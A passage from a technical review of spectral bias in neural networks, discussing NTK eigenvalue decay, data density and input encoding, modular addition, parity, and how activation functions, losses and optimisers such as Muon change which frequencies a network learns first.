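This matters for explanations of why depth helps. Theorists have constructed functions that a deep network can approximate with far fewer units than a shallow one, though for many of these constructions no one knows an efficient way to train a network to find them. The kernel theory provides no such advantage for fully connected ReLU networks, because the kernel of a network with three or more layers can express essentially the same functions as the kernel of a two-layer network with bias terms. Depth may still help by changing the constants, or through feature learning,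 in which the kernel itself changes during training. But any explanation of deep networks' success based on a spectral bias derived from the NTK must account for the two-layer network having the same bias, up to a constant.

The result is specific to the activation function and the architecture. Bietti and Bach do not rule out a benefit from depth in convolutional networks. If the units output only 0 or 1 and only the last layer is trained, adding layers makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency, which weakens spectral bias. Gradient descent can't train the inner layers of such a network, though, because a small change to their parameters almost never changes a unit's output. With infinitely smooth activation functions, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $k$, so the bias against high frequencies is much stronger than for ReLUs.

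### An argument from the shape of ReLU networks

Rahaman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming great width or a constant kernel. A ReLU network of any size computes a function made of flat pieces. With one input, its graph is a chain of straight segments. The slope is constant along each segment and changes only at the joints, so the slope of the slope is zero except for spikes at the joints. A spike contains all frequencies equally. Taking the slope twice multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by a factor proportional to $k^2$, so the components of the original function fall as $1/k^2$. With $d$ inputs, the components fall as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, but only as $k^{-2}$ at right angles to the boundaries between the flat pieces.

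"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" shows that the number of linear pieces in a network's function, times its steepest slope, limits how large the high-frequency components can be. The slope can't exceed a product of the sizes of the layers' weights. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. In the paper's experiments with sums of sine waves, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

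The other consequence is that the residual at frequency $k$ can't change faster than the parameters' effect on that frequency allows. With one input, moving a joint slightly changes the function by something close to a step, whose components fall only as $1/k$. In general, a parameter's effect on frequency $k$ falls at a rate between $1/k$ and $1/k^d$, depending on the direction.

This argument covers networks that the kernel theory does not, but its conclusions are weaker. It gives an upper limit on how fast high frequencies can change, but doesn't guarantee that low ones change faster. The constants in that limit depend on the current parameters, so it doesn't give a learning time for any particular frequency.

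### What fixed features add

*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) studies models that add up fixed functions and train only the weights. A linearised network is one such model, with the entries of $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ as its fixed functions. In these models, the damping of a wave depends on the sum of the squares of the weights' effects on it. This connects the two arguments, because if each effect falls as $1/k$, the squares fall as $1/k^2$, which is the kernel theory's rate on the circle.

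The kernel also shows that the preference for low frequencies comes from the model's features, not from gradient descent itself. Gradient descent learns fastest whatever those features make easiest to change. Consider a model that adds up two functions, $0.1\sin x$ and $\sin 5x$, with a trainable weight on each. Changing the first weight changes the output by a tenth as much as changing the second, so its eigenvalue is a hundredth as large, and gradient descent learns $\sin 5x$ a hundred times faster than $\sin x$.

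Wang and Gu say a model may show little of a high frequency either because it can't represent the wave or because it learns the wave slowly. They call the two factors capacity and speed, and the damping coefficient is their product. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has zero capacity for $\cos 3\theta$, so more training won't help. More training does help a network with bias terms, which is only slow at high frequencies. A plot of the error at each frequency after a fixed number of steps would not distinguish the two cases.

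The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the model's output contains a vanishing share of the target's highest frequencies at every stage of training. But it also states that lower frequencies need not always converge faster. Unless each wave is an eigenfunction, the residual at one frequency also affects the residuals at other frequencies, and the order in which two waves are learned has to be worked out from bounds on their learning times. The paper tests these results on sums of Legendre polynomials and of trigonometric functions. Because the functions in its models never change, it provides no new evidence about networks that learn their own features. It does show that, even where the mathematics is exact, low frequencies are learned first only under certain conditions.

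### The assumptions

The exponential law, the link to frequency and the rate $k^{-d}$ need different assumptions. The exponential law needs these:

- The network is very wide, and its starting parameters have a suitable scale. The convergence theorem that Basri and colleagues rely on asks for a width of at least $n^7$ for $n$ training points, up to constants. For their 1,001 points that is about $10^{21}$ units, but networks of 4,000 units already followed the predictions closely. The proof evidently demands far more than the effect does.
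- The parameters barely move, so that the kernel stays constant. Bietti and Mairal point out that this leaves out something common in practice, the way early layers of image networks develop useful detectors for edges and textures.
- The loss is the squared error, which makes the correction on each example proportional to its residual. Basri and colleagues also tried cross-entropy with a deep network on the circle. Learning time grew as $k^{2.34}$, so the order survived in that test although the derivation doesn't cover it.
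- The steps are small and use the whole training set each time. Steps that are too large make the parts with the largest eigenvalues grow instead of shrink.

The original proof by Jacot and colleagues also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. They thought this assumption was unnecessary and used ReLUs in their own experiments. For two-layer ReLU networks, *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) separately proves that gradient descent removes each pattern at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

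The derivation can link eigenvalues to frequencies only if the kernel depends solely on the angle between inputs and there are enough data to cover a sphere evenly. The exponent $d$ then comes from the ReLU. If the data are uneven, the exponential law still holds in the kernel regime, but its patterns are generally no longer spherical harmonics, so the theorem no longer implies that the network learns low frequencies first.

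## Deciding what counts as a frequency

Real data rarely cover a sphere evenly, and the person preparing them can usually choose the coordinates as well. For example, the air temperature in one town over a year rises and falls 365 times as a function of the hours since 1 January. If the inputs are instead the time of day and the date, the temperature is roughly one slow wave in each. The readings are the same in both cases, so whether the daily cycle counts as "high-frequency" depends more on how time is encoded than on the weather.

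A function has a frequency only relative to some set of input coordinates. How soon a network learns the function also depends on where the data lie in those coordinates.

### A wave along a winding curve

Rahaman and colleagues showed this with training points on a closed curve in the plane. A point's position $z$ along the curve runs from 0 to 1. Its direction from the centre turns once around as $z$ increases, and its distance from the centre is

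$$R(z) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi L z)$$

The curve is a circle when $L = 0$ and a flower with $L$ petals otherwise. The target was a sum of ten waves in $z$, with frequencies $20, 40, \ldots, 200$, sampled at 1,000 evenly spaced positions. The network received only the two plane coordinates of each point, not $z$.

The target was the same function of $z$ on every curve, but the network learned it more easily on curves with more petals, and its spectral bias clearly weakened. Rahaman and colleagues then turned the task into classification by dividing a single wave into two classes. They tested frequencies from 50 to 400 and curves with up to 20 petals. For a given frequency, accuracy improved as they added petals.

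The reason is easy to see for a wave that rises and falls 20 times along a flower with 20 petals. Rearranging the formula for $R$ gives $\sin(2\pi L z) = 2(R-1)$, so this wave is twice the distance from the centre, minus 2. On the circle, every point is equally far from the centre, so the network has to produce all 20 oscillations itself. More generally, the frequency along the curve is the frequency in the plane multiplied by how fast the curve moves through the plane. The 20-petal flower is about 6.5 times as long as the circle, so the crests of a 200-cycle wave are on average about 0.2 apart along it, compared with 0.03 on the circle.

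The training points also leave the function undetermined away from the curve. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks on the 200-cycle wave with 20 petals, varying only their random starting parameters. Both classified the points on the curve almost perfectly but gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane. So counting how often the right answer changes along a natural path through the data doesn't show how hard the task is for a network, or what the network will do off that path.

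### Re-encoding the input

The flower happens to give the network a convenient encoding, but an engineer can also design one. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) worked with networks that store a picture as a function that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. When trained on raw positions, such a network produces a blurry picture, because the fine detail is a high-frequency function of position.

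Their remedy is to replace the position $v$ with a list of sines and cosines before it enters the network:

$$\gamma(v) = [a_1\cos 2\pi b_1 v,\; a_1\sin 2\pi b_1 v,\; \ldots,\; a_m\cos 2\pi b_m v,\; a_m\sin 2\pi b_m v]$$

These are called Fourier features. The similarity of two encoded positions, measured by their dot product, is

$$\gamma(v_1)\cdot\gamma(v_2) = \sum_j a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j(v_1-v_2)\big)$$

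All the encoded positions have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, where the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on this dot product. The engineer's choice of frequencies $b_j$ and weights $a_j$ therefore sets the kernel's eigenvalues, which determine how fast the network learns each frequency in $v$.

Tancik and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional signal whose amplitudes fell in proportion to 1/frequency, using 32 training points. They used every whole-number frequency $j$ from 1 to 16, with weight $a_j = 1/j^p$. Increasing $p$ reduces the share of the fast waves until almost nothing but the slowest wave remains. At the largest $p$, the network essentially never learned the high frequencies, but at smaller values it learned all of them, as the kernel theory predicted. Training error kept falling as $p$ decreased, but test error was lowest at $p = 1$ and rose at smaller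 $p$, where the network began to fill the gaps between training points with spurious fast waves.

The network, the training method, and the target as a function of $v$ were the same throughout, so whether such a network "cannot learn fine detail" depends on one line of preprocessing. The best setting depended on how much fast variation the signal contained, so neither making high frequencies easy to learn nor making them hard reliably gives low test error.

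### Where the data are dense

Fixing the coordinates is still not enough, because most datasets are crowded in some regions and sparse in others. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what this does to a wide two-layer network whose inputs lie on a circle. If $p(x)$ is the density of the data at position $x$, taken to be constant within each of several stretches of the circle, an eigenfunction $f$ of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

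$$f''(x) = -\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x)$$

Within a stretch of constant density $p$, the solutions are waves with a frequency proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. An eigenfunction therefore oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense, yet the network learns all of it at one rate. Numerical checks with a deep network gave the same local frequencies.

In this setting, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2/p$, where $p$ is the lowest density on the circle. Experiments suggest that it grows as $k^d/p$ for $d$ input coordinates. The network still learns low frequencies first within any region of even density, but it can learn a high frequency in a dense region before a lower one in a sparse region. On the circle, it takes about as long to fit frequency 1 in one region as to fit frequency 10 in another with data a hundred times denser.

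Uneven data density complicates the case for early stopping. Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of a slow and a fast wave, with dense data on one part of the circle and sparse data on the rest. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave well in the sparse part, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense part. If the fast wave had been noise, the network could not have been stopped at a time when it had fitted all of the signal without also fitting noise.

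*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that a frequency bias remains when the data are unevenly distributed. The proof uses a quadrature rule (a way of approximating an integral by a weighted sum over sample points) that depends on where the data lie. A claim about what a network learns first must still specify the region of inputs, because the network may fit a rare situation late even if the correct response to it is smooth.

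### The directions in which the data vary most

The spread of the data can also determine the order of learning, even when no oscillation is involved. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, so the whole network is equivalent to multiplying the input by one table of weights.

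Rotate the inputs so that the first axis points in the direction of greatest variation, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components of the data. In a wide network with $L$ layers and step size $\mu$, the weights on axis $j$ after $t$ steps are approximately

$$w_j(t) \approx (1-\mu L d_j)^t\, w_j(0) + \big[1-(1-\mu L d_j)^t\big]\, w_j^{\text{best}}$$

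at least early in training. Here $d_j$ measures the spread of the data along that axis, as a sum of squares, and $w_j^{\text{best}}$ is the optimal value. The weights approach their best values fastest along the axes with the largest $d_j$. The labels determine what the best values are, but they have no effect on the rate. Units do have an effect. If one input is a length and someone converts it from metres to millimetres, its $d_j$ grows a millionfold and the network learns to use it a million times faster relative to the other inputs.

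A linear function cannot oscillate, so frequency in the usual sense doesn't explain this order. Hacohen and Weinshall confirmed the role of the data's spread by whitening the inputs, which rescales them to vary equally in all directions. This removed the preference for particular directions. On ordinary images, two-layer linear networks showed the familiar pattern of learning shuffled labels more slowly than true ones, but on whitened images they learned both at the same rate.

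Nonlinear networks only partly follow this pattern. Hacohen and Weinshall measured how consistently different networks learn a dataset's images in the same order. With VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, whitening CIFAR-10 reduced this consistency much less than it did for linear networks. But among the 20% of images that the networks learned first, whitening cut the consistency by about half. The main directions of the data seem to matter most at the start of training.

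They also tested whether spectral bias could explain the order in which networks learn images. For each image, they computed the share of its nearest neighbours in the same class, since a network presumably needs a high-frequency function to separate an image from neighbours with different labels. Over four datasets, the correlation between this share and how early networks learn the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.51 when they measured nearness in pixels, and from 0.54 to 0.85 when they measured it in the values of the network's last hidden layer.

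A function that is high-frequency in pixels can thus be low-frequency in the representation the network builds. But the second set of correlations doesn't show that low frequency caused early learning. Training itself brings images of the same class together in the last hidden layer, and it has had the most time to do this for the images the network learned first. Hacohen and Weinshall similarly write that spectral bias does not necessarily govern learning before the network has such a representation.

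*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* extends the idea to some nonlinear networks. It proves that when the random weights start at a particular "critical" setting, the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation between the untrained network's outputs for different inputs as first the width and then the depth become very large. If the inputs are not too large, this correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves, which is why the paper claims that networks learn the dataset's main patterns first.

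The paper's example encodes a number as many random waves with frequencies centred on $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$. The eigenvalue for frequency $\omega$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With $\mu = 0$, the eigenvalue falls steadily as the frequency rises, which is ordinary spectral bias. With $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130,000 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network learns the fast wave much sooner.

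This is a result about eigenvalues in the kernel regime. It assumes bounded, smooth activation functions such as the sine, which excludes the ReLU, and most of the paper's numerical checks use the sine. Still, it agrees with the Fourier-feature experiments, which used ReLUs, that the encoding determines which frequencies the network learns early.

### Function frequency and image frequency

People who discuss image models often confuse image frequency, the fineness of detail within a picture, with function frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output varies as the whole picture changes. Four simple functions of a picture show that either can be high or low without the other:

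| | Output varies slowly | Output varies rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on coarse detail | average brightness | sine of 1,000 times the average brightness |
| Depends on fine detail | strength of a one-pixel checkerboard pattern | sine of 1,000 times that strength |

The strength of the checkerboard pattern in an image is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so it is as smooth a function of those values as the average brightness is, even though it depends entirely on the image's finest detail.

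Part of the confusion probably comes from networks like Tancik and colleagues', which take in one position and return one colour. Such a network's function is the picture itself, so its function frequency and image frequency are the same. A classifier takes in a whole picture as a single point in its input space, so function frequency and image frequency are different quantities.

They can still be related through the data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer several explanations for why their networks learned label noise most readily along coarse image patterns. Coarse patterns are stronger in natural images, so the data may in effect be denser in those directions, as in Basri and colleagues' theory. The convolutional design may also favour coarse patterns whatever the data, or several causes may combine, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

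*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* shows how a study's conclusion can depend on which frequency it measures. The paper replaced the ReLUs in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, with progressively smoother activation functions. Its measure is the ratio of the output's sensitivity to coarse detail to its sensitivity to fine detail. In one version of the model, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older score, based on how much the output changes along a path between two whole images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. The paper treats this as evidence that its measure is more informative. But smoother activations could equally have made the model rely less on fine detail without making its output vary less from image to image. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, and only the older score is close to measuring that.

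### Modular addition has no low frequencies to prefer

For some inputs, there is no way to say which frequencies are low. One example is the usual input for addition modulo $p$, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$, so that $3 + 6 = 2$ when $p = 7$. Researchers usually give the numbers to a network in one-hot form, with a separate input for each number from 0 to $p-1$, set to 1 if that number is present and to 0 otherwise. In this encoding, any two different numbers are equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 6.

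One can still write waves over the numbers. For $p = 7$ there are three distinct frequencies apart from zero, because $\cos(2\pi k x/7)$ has the same values for $k$ and $7-k$:

| Number $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

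Each row contains the same seven values in a different order. Frequency 1 looks smoother only because the columns are arranged from 0 to 6, and the network has no access to that order.

We can now rename every number by doubling it modulo 7, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 6, 4 becomes 1, 5 becomes 3 and 6 becomes 5. The sum $3 + 6 = 2$ becomes $6 + 5 = 4$, which is also correct. Every other sum stays correct too, because doubling both numbers doubles their total, so the renamed task is still addition modulo 7. But the frequencies change. A wave of frequency 1 over the new names has frequency 2 over the old ones, since $\cos(2\pi\cdot 2x/7)$ is the second row of the table. Similarly, frequency 2 becomes 4, which is the same as 3, and frequency 3 becomes 6, which is the same as 1.

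Renaming the numbers only reorders the network's inputs and outputs. The starting weights are random and come from the same distribution for every number, and training treats all the numbers alike. If the training examples are a random selection of sums, each renamed version of the training set is also as likely as the original. A network that tended to learn frequency 1 would therefore have to learn frequency 2 just as often. A single run may favour some frequencies by chance, but over many random starts and training sets the chances are equal. For any prime $p$, multiplying by a suitable number turns any non-zero frequency into any other, so the argument covers them all. It can fail for a composite modulus, because multiplying can give two numbers the same name, as doubling modulo 6 does with 0 and 3.

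The NTK gives the same result. In a fully connected network with one-hot inputs, the kernel's value for two sums depends only on whether they share both numbers, one or neither. Over the full addition table, every wave $\cos(2\pi k(a+b)/p)$ with $k \neq 0$ then has the same eigenvalue. Any other table of values whose rows and columns each add up to zero, including a random one, also has this eigenvalue. The constant kernel therefore has no bias towards low frequencies here, or towards waves over noise.

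Trained networks do find waves, which must therefore come from feature learning. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises earlier work, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of the form

$$\sum_k \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big)$$

where $k$ runs over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, whatever its frequency. With $p = 113$ and only one frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.9985, again whatever the frequency. Adding more waves widens the gap, because different frequencies have different runners-up.

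Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified the frequencies in networks trained on this task. Their main network used five of the 56 available. Four others, trained from different random starts, used the same method with different frequencies, and the number of them varied. This fits the symmetry argument, under which the choice is random. Five networks are too few to test whether all 56 frequencies are equally likely, but the symmetry implies that they are.

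Sparse waves also appear in other settings. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that most neurons respond mainly to a single frequency, both in networks that generalise long after memorising the training data (grokking) and in networks that improve steadily. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports sparse frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. These networks all use few frequencies, which is a different kind of simplicity from using low frequencies. Whether a network settles on frequency 2 or frequency 40 is not evidence for or against spectral bias.

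The result would be different if the experimenter supplied each number as a single quantity, such as $a/p$. Renaming the numbers would no longer reorder the inputs, 3 would be closer to 4 than to 6, and a preference for low frequencies would be possible again.

### Parity and short descriptions

Low frequency and short description length are different kinds of simplicity, though they are easy to confuse. A function's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The difference is clearest for functions of bits.

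Write each of $n$ bits as 1 or −1. Any function of them is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient, just as a curve is a sum of waves. The number of bits in a product is its degree, which plays the part of frequency. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3$$

Three of its terms have degree 1 and one has degree 3. The parity of $n$ bits is the single product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$. It has degree $n$, the highest possible, yet a one-line program can compute it.

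Conversely, a low-frequency function can require a long description. A function of 100 bits with no term above degree 2 can have 5,051 coefficients, and if these are arbitrary, the function has no shorter description than a list of them. Among curves, a sum of the 20 slowest waves with arbitrary amplitudes takes 20 numbers to write down, while $\sin(2\pi \cdot 1{,}000{,}000\,x)$ has a very high frequency but a short formula.

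*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias* defines a function's complexity by the relative size of its highest derivatives, and says this roughly matches the intuition behind Kolmogorov complexity. But the two measures give opposite results for $\sin(1000x)$. Each derivative is 1,000 times larger than the one before, so the derivative measure grows without limit as higher derivatives are included, while the function's Kolmogorov complexity is low because its formula is short.

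A change of coordinates can also alter a function's frequency greatly while barely affecting its description length. Suppose we replace the bits with their running products, so that $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_1x_2$, ..., $z_n = x_1x_2\cdots x_n$. No information is lost, because each original bit after the first is $x_i = z_{i-1}z_i$. In the new coordinates parity is $z_n$, which has degree 1, while every original bit except the first has degree 2. The frequency of parity has dropped from the highest possible value to the lowest that a non-constant function can have. Its description length has hardly changed, because a short program converts one set of coordinates into the other.

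Evidence that networks learn low frequencies early is therefore not evidence that they learn short programs early. The two ideas lead to opposite predictions on parity, and the network in Xu and colleagues' parity experiment generalised badly, as a bias toward low frequencies would predict. That experiment used raw bits and a particular kind of network, so separate evidence is needed for transformers, the networks behind language models.

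## Checking that the bias holds for the network at hand

Even when the input coordinates are settled and "high frequency" has a clear meaning, a network's design and training affect how late it learns high frequencies. Most of the evidence so far comes from ReLU networks with small random starting weights, trained on squared error with ordinary gradient descent. Changing one of these can weaken or remove the bias, and one combination of changes reverses it.

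### The activation function

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, replaced the ReLU with a "hat", a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0:

$$\text{Hat}(u) = \begin{cases} u & 0 \le u < 1 \\ 2-u & 1 \le u < 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a network has one input and $n$ units, the points where the units change slope are evenly spaced, and only the output weights are trained. As in the kernel theory, each pattern in the residual then shrinks at a rate set by an eigenvalue. With ReLUs, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$, and rapidly oscillating patterns have the small eigenvalues. With hat-shaped activation functions just wide enough to overlap their neighbours, the ratio stays below a fixed limit however many units there are.

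The difference comes from how much of the curve each unit affects. Changing a ReLU's output weight tilts all of the curve on one side of its kink, so a narrow bump requires several units with large weights that nearly cancel. A narrow hat is already a bump, so a network of hats can raise the curve in one place and lower it nearby about as easily as it can raise it in both.

But the hat has to be narrow. In this network the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and $u$ never exceeds 1, so it never reaches the downward slope of a hat of the original width, and the hat behaves exactly like a ReLU. The bias disappears only if the activation function or larger weights multiply $u$ by a large number. With a ReLU, this would only multiply the output by the same number.

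This makes the paper's most striking experiment hard to interpret. On Rahaman and colleagues' sum of ten waves, the ReLU network still had a training error near $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 passes through the data, while a hat network reached $10^{-22}$ after 800. But the hat network also started from larger weights and used a different learning rate. Xu and colleagues had already found that large starting weights can hide the order of learning.

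Two other experiments are fairer. In one, both networks had the same starting weights and learning rate and learned a slow wave plus a weaker, faster one that served as noise. During training, the ReLU network's error on the clean wave changed differently for each noise frequency, as expected from spectral bias, while the hat network's error changed in nearly the same way for all of them. The hat's input was multiplied by 100, so this experiment tests the shape and the scale together. In the other, the two networks again started from the same distribution of weights and used the same learning rate, and the hat network reproduced a greyscale photograph much more sharply. These results support the claim that a hat can remove the bias when its input is suitably scaled, but they don't show that the shape alone is enough.

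Smooth activation functions can strengthen the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* used small networks to reconstruct very smooth functions from physics, and found that ReLUs gave less smooth and less accurate results than tanh (an S-shaped curve) or GELU (a rounded version of the ReLU). This agrees with the kernel theory, in which smoother activations make the eigenvalues fall faster. But this effect of smoothness holds for modest weights, and tanh behaves very differently when the weights are large.

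### What untrained networks compute

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for biases that exist before training. They gave networks random weights, computed the output on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, and measured its complexity in three ways: the average frequency of its Fourier components, weighted by their size; the average degree of the polynomials needed to build it; and its size after compression. The three measures agreed closely.

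With ReLUs, virtually every random network computed a simple function, at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the complexity rose steeply with both. Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which need not be low. Other components shift it too:

| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
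| More units per layer | unchanged |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard spread | no longer depends on the size of the weights |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | low at any depth, for every activation tested |
| Gating, which multiplies two internal signals together | higher, even with ReLUs |

Like Rahaman and colleagues' argument from perturbed parameters, these results concern how much of the parameter space complex functions take up, and don't directly show the order of learning. This distinction explains why three findings about width seem to conflict but can all be true. In Hong and colleagues' analysis, adding units widens the gap between the patterns learned fastest and slowest, because a wider network can represent finer patterns, which are learned slowest. Teney and colleagues found that width makes no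 difference to a typical random function. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider image classifiers learned a given frequency more easily.

To test whether the preferred complexity matters after training, Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depends on whether the sum of the list leaves a remainder of at most $M/2$ when divided by $M$. The network receives each number as a single quantity, not in one-hot form. They used $M = 10$, 7 and 4, and a smaller $M$ makes the label alternate faster. A ReLU network could reach perfect training accuracy on all three versions but generalised only when $M = 10$. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations generalised on all three once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the activation's input, with faster targets needing a larger constant. Other activations failed at every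 setting, so matching the complexity of the target helps but isn't enough.

An earlier study by Sameera Ramasinghe and others found that networks whose starting function contains high frequencies also learn high frequencies better, and concluded that the starting function influences the final one. Teney and colleagues tested this by taking a network that prefers simple functions and starting it from a complex one. Training did not lead to a complex solution. The architecture therefore seems to explain both the starting function and the final one, so predicting a network's bias calls for examining the architecture across many random draws of its weights instead of a single starting function.

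### Tasks that suit a weaker bias

If activation functions set the bias, one can search for the activation that generalises best on a given task and check whether networks trained with it are simpler or more complex than ReLU networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function. The outer loop adjusted the activation, a chain of about 50 short line segments, to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round used new random weights and a new data split, so that the activation would not depend on one particular set of weights or split. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell in total along straight lines between training examples.

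On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activations barely improved on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a function very similar to the GELU, which is already widely used.

The result changed when the network had to output the class label as a number for the same images. This function is awkward because a 4 and a 9 can look alike, but their labels differ by 5. Learned activations clearly improved accuracy on this task, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. In ordinary classification, accuracy and complexity showed no such correlation.

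Results were mixed on tabular data with few columns. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. ReLU networks often do worse on such data than decision trees, which split it at sharp thresholds. Over 16 datasets, learned activations closed this gap on average. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and on some it was low enough for ReLU networks to do well.

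In another test, each training image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A learned activation could make the network rely more on either half, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digit.

The outer loop optimised the activations for accuracy on held-out data, so they may have helped for reasons other than complexity. On one regression dataset, networks with learned activations and networks with ReLUs differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity. Teney and colleagues also report that learned activations made networks generalise about ten times sooner on addition modulo 27. The inputs were one-hot, so a weaker preference for low frequencies can't explain the speed-up. The learned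 activation resembled a sine wave, which suits a periodic task whatever the frequency. The experiments do show that the ReLU's bias fits image classification unusually well, and much of the evidence for that bias's benefits comes from image classification.

### Starting weights and the loss

The size of the starting weights can affect the final function even in linear networks, which have no activation function. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) studied such networks with inputs of 1 or −1, where one input stays fixed during training and varies afterwards. If the fixed input is always 1, a constant term and a weight on that input have the same effect on the training outputs. A one-layer model that starts from zero divides this effect equally between them because their gradients are the same. In deeper linear networks, or ones with smaller starting weights, the error on new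 data approached the value expected from a network that doesn't use the fixed input and puts the whole effect into the constant, the term of lowest degree. A bias towards low degree can therefore depend on depth and starting scale.

The bias also depends on the loss. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplied each ReLU by a hat function so that it affected only a short stretch of the input. Under squared error, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 in models of the same size. Some methods for solving differential equations use a loss that compares slopes instead of values, and under that loss the same change reversed the bias, so the model learned high frequencies first. The slope of a wave is proportional to its frequency $k$, so its contribution to such a loss grows as $k^2$. This factor favors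 high frequencies once the hat functions have made the rates roughly equal. When only the output weights of an ordinary ReLU network are trained, the rates fall as $1/k^4$ under squared error, so the factor $k^2$ only weakens the bias.

### The optimiser

Muon is a training method that has recently become popular for language models, including DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for each layer's weights is a table of numbers that can be split into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Gradient descent changes the weights along each pattern in proportion to its strength. Muon instead sets all the non-zero strengths to 1, so it takes equally large steps along weak and strong patterns.

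In a two-layer linear network one can work out the consequences exactly. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a feature in the data and $\theta$ the amount the network has learned so far. Under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give these rates of learning:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(\lambda - \theta) \qquad\qquad \text{simplified Muon: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,\operatorname{sign}(\lambda - \theta)$$

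Suppose two features have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at $\theta = 0.001$. Gradient descent learns half of the strong feature by $t = 2.1$ and half of the weak one by $t = 6.9$. Simplified Muon increases both at the same rate, so it gets halfway on the weak feature first, at $t = 1.4$ against 2.8 for the strong one. (The units of time differ between the two methods, so only the order within each is meaningful.)

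Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether this matters for nonlinear networks. They added one bright pixel, whose position revealed the digit, to every MNIST training image, then trained a convolutional network and tested it on images without the pixel. With stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, the network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than with Muon. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the shape. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the strong feature and gradient descent learned it first. Muon did better in that case, so neither method is generally safer against misleading features.

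A second experiment had seven sources of input and seven of output, all sharing one hidden layer. The task was to map four symbols to four fixed vectors, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learned the common rule and applied it to the other 35 pairings. With a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but generalised poorly to the rest.

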